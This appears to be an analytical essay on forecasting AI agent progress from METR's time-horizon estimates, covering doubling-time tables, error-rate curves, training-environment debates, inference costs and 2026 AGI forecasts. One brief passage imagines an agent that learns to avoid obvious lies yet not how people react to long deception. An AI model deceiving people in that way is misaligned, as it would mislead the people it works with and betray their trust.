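METR's time-horizon estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR gives only a lower limit of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, because it considers longer estimates unreliable with its current tasks. It also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The recent estimates are therefore too uncertain to show whether growth has sped up or slowed since the spring.

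The table extends the trend from 16 hours in March 2026. It counts a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Year-long tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 12 months | Mid-2029 | Early 2033 |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's task time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of this range is 11 times the bottom, equivalent to 14 months of growth if the horizon doubles every four months. *Time Horizon 1.1* uses a revised set of tasks and estimates 5 hours 20 minutes for the same model, and a correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%.

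METR also warns against reading the number as the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish much faster than people, so an agent might spend far less than a year on a year-long task in the table.

The dates also apply only to tasks like METR's, which mostly involve software. METR found a 40- to 100-fold gap between these tasks and work done through a screen. If both kept a four-month doubling time, screen work would trail software by about two years.

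### Whether task length measures difficulty

Every date in the table depends on the assumption that longer tasks are harder in a regular way. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* disputes this, arguing that tasks can be difficult in different ways that can't be compared by time alone. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, factoring an enormous number and persuading a head of state to end a war would all take a very long time, but for unrelated reasons. A reply in the discussion of the piece defends METR's trend as an empirical regularity, like the scaling laws for language models, which also proved useful before anyone could derive them from first principles. The reply is convincing for tasks similar to those METR tested, but it gives little reason to extend the trend to other kinds of work.

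*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* distinguishes two reasons why longer tasks may be harder. They may require insights that the model isn't intelligent enough to reach, or they may have more steps at which it can make a fatal mistake. If mistakes are the problem, a model with any chance of making a fatal one at each step will eventually fail as tasks get longer, however intelligent it is.

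The error rate also seems to change during a task. According to a comment on *A slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing…*, a curve in which AI agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task fits the data almost as well as a constant error rate. The formula is

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*K*),

where *t* is the length of the task and *h* the task time horizon at 50% success. The error rate is constant if *K* is 1 and falls during the task if *K* is smaller. The table uses 0.6 as an example.

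| Length of task | Success rate, *K* = 1 | Success rate, *K* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of *h* | 93% | 84% |
| *h* | 50% | 50% |
| Twice *h* | 25% | 35% |
| Ten times *h* | 0.1% | 6% |

If an agent's error rate falls as a task goes on, the agent is less reliable on short tasks than its time horizon suggests, but much more likely to complete very long ones. This helps reinforcement learning, which works far more easily when the agent succeeds 6% of the time than when it succeeds 0.1% of the time.

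According to the comment, the error rate falls even more sharply for humans. This would help explain an observation in *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*. Employers use week-long trials to choose people for jobs that last years, because someone who does well for a week will usually do well for much longer. AI agents can already pass many of these trials but can do far fewer of the jobs.

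*The scale problem in AI* gives a reason training might produce this pattern. An agent that trains on 15-minute episodes may learn to avoid obvious lies, for example, without learning how people organise against someone who has deceived them for months. Longer episodes would help, but they take longer to collect, and running many copies in parallel doesn't shorten any single episode. If collection time became the main constraint, the length of tasks that agents can learn might grow only in proportion to calendar time.

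The essay also describes two ways around the problem of episode length. An agent can combine short skills into a long activity, such as a train journey, which consists of many moments that all follow the same simple rules. It can also learn about slow processes from text, because a history book compresses decades into a few pages. Language models can do both, so episode length constrains them less than it constrains an agent that starts from scratch.

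A commenter on *The scale problem in AI* doubts that longer tasks are always harder. An agent can use extra time to correct errors, test guesses or delegate work. For example, a manager who sometimes hires the wrong person can replace them later, and a language model often solves a problem only because it writes out a long chain of reasoning. Much of the apparent difficulty of long tasks may also come from exploration, which good demonstrations can reduce.

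OpenAI Five, for example, learned to fight the game's strongest monster for an item that revives a hero, although the item might not help until 20 or 30 minutes later, far beyond the reward horizon. It could probably learn this because its value estimate credited the fight as soon as the team had the item.

Another participant replied that a longer task gives rare events, such as a recession or a hidden failure by a subordinate, more time to occur. A plan for such a task has to survive surprises that almost never appear in short episodes. The first commenter answered that people handle rare events badly too, and that an AI trained on centuries of financial records would know more about crashes than any individual. Such knowledge helps with surprises that resemble past ones, but it is less useful in war or politics, where opponents look for something new.

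### Better environments and the existing trend

The most optimistic position relies on a rapid expansion of training environments. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data will limit further progress and that agents will come to learn mainly from their own experience. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, expects that training in a wide range of environments will enable agents to do new tasks from a few examples, just as training on a wide range of text enabled GPT-3 to do so.

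The recent gains on software tasks and ARC-AGI-3 make this plausible. But the comparison with GPT-3 depends on transfer to new kinds of tasks, and there is still only weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces it.

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in 2025, accepts that better environments will be important but doubts that they will speed up progress beyond the existing trend. Companies were already improving their environments in late 2024 and 2025, which helped produce that trend. He expects any long-running trend to consist of many advances that each look revolutionary to the people working on them, and progress would slow without new ones.

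One objection is that companies neglected environments until recently and could now catch up. Greenblatt replies that the additional effort has to come from other projects that were probably almost as valuable. Another objection is that companies waste much of their compute on badly managed training runs. He doubts that better management could raise effective compute more than fourfold, which is equivalent to half a year of progress, because a company losing more than that could train at a quarter of the scale until it had solved its problems.

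The most serious objection is that models will soon build environments for themselves. Greenblatt expects their help to increase gradually, and guesses that they could build good environments mostly on their own once they completed 24-hour tasks 80% of the time. In 2025 he thought this might take three years, but the trend now suggests an earlier date. Given 50% success on 16-hour tasks in March 2026, the two error curves in the table imply 80% success on tasks of about 5 hours (*K* = 1) or 2.4 hours (*K* = 0.6). If the task length at 80% success doubles every four months, it would reach 24 hours in late 2026 or the first half of 2027.

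Greenblatt also allows for a breakthrough. He counts perhaps two advances in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning and generative pretraining. A rate of one per decade implies a 26% chance of at least one in any three years. He would also accept one every 20 years, which would lower the chance to 14%, or one every seven, which would raise it to 35%.

His forecast has been too low so far. In 2025 he expected models to complete half of all easily verified month-long tasks in about three years. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, that requires task length to double about every 6.5 months. METR's estimates more than tripled in the six months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, a doubling time of about 3.4 months. This counts against the pace he predicted but not necessarily against his main argument, because METR's trend since 2024 already had a doubling time of 89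 days, and the newer models' progress is not unusual compared with that trend.

### Whether returns will slow

Progress will probably slow if Ord is right that companies can't keep increasing reward training so quickly. If *k* is 1.3 and efficiency still triples each year, cutting compute growth from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year would lengthen the doubling time of task length from four months to about seven. Agents would then reach month-long tasks in early 2028 instead of spring 2027.

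Ord expects most further gains from this kind of training to require models to write orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens, which raises the cost of every use. In his paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he notes that METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens, including input, on each task in one of its test suites. If 16 million tokens are enough for a 90-minute task and the number grows in proportion to task length, a month-long task would take about 1.8 billion. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, each attempt would cost $1,800. A month of an engineer's work at $100 an hour would cost $16,700, so the agent would be much cheaper, even if it needed several attempts.

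However, if the agent reread its whole history at every step, the number of tokens would grow with the square of the length of the task, and an attempt would cost about $200,000. The cost of long tasks may therefore depend heavily on how well agents summarise their earlier work and how cheaply they can reuse stored input.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has put artificial general intelligence about a decade away. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticised reinforcement learning for its crude credit assignment. This is a real weakness, but developers still train agents on attempts with hundreds of tool calls. The weakness is better evidence that training will stay expensive than that progress will stop.

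Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, so the evidence so far can't test his forecast.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The latest forecasts still disagree by decades. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050, while experienced forecasters with strong records gave 2047. Both dates assume AGI arrives before 2100.

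Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could complete half of METR's month-long software tasks and still be far from that standard, particularly in work with no automatic check of the result. But definitions don't explain the whole gap. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

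Evidence from real research work is less favourable to the early dates. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models have improved rapidly on benchmarks. OpenAI says it has already built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet according to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Agents that need this help can still save researchers a great deal of time, but forecasts of fully automated research depend on agents working without it.
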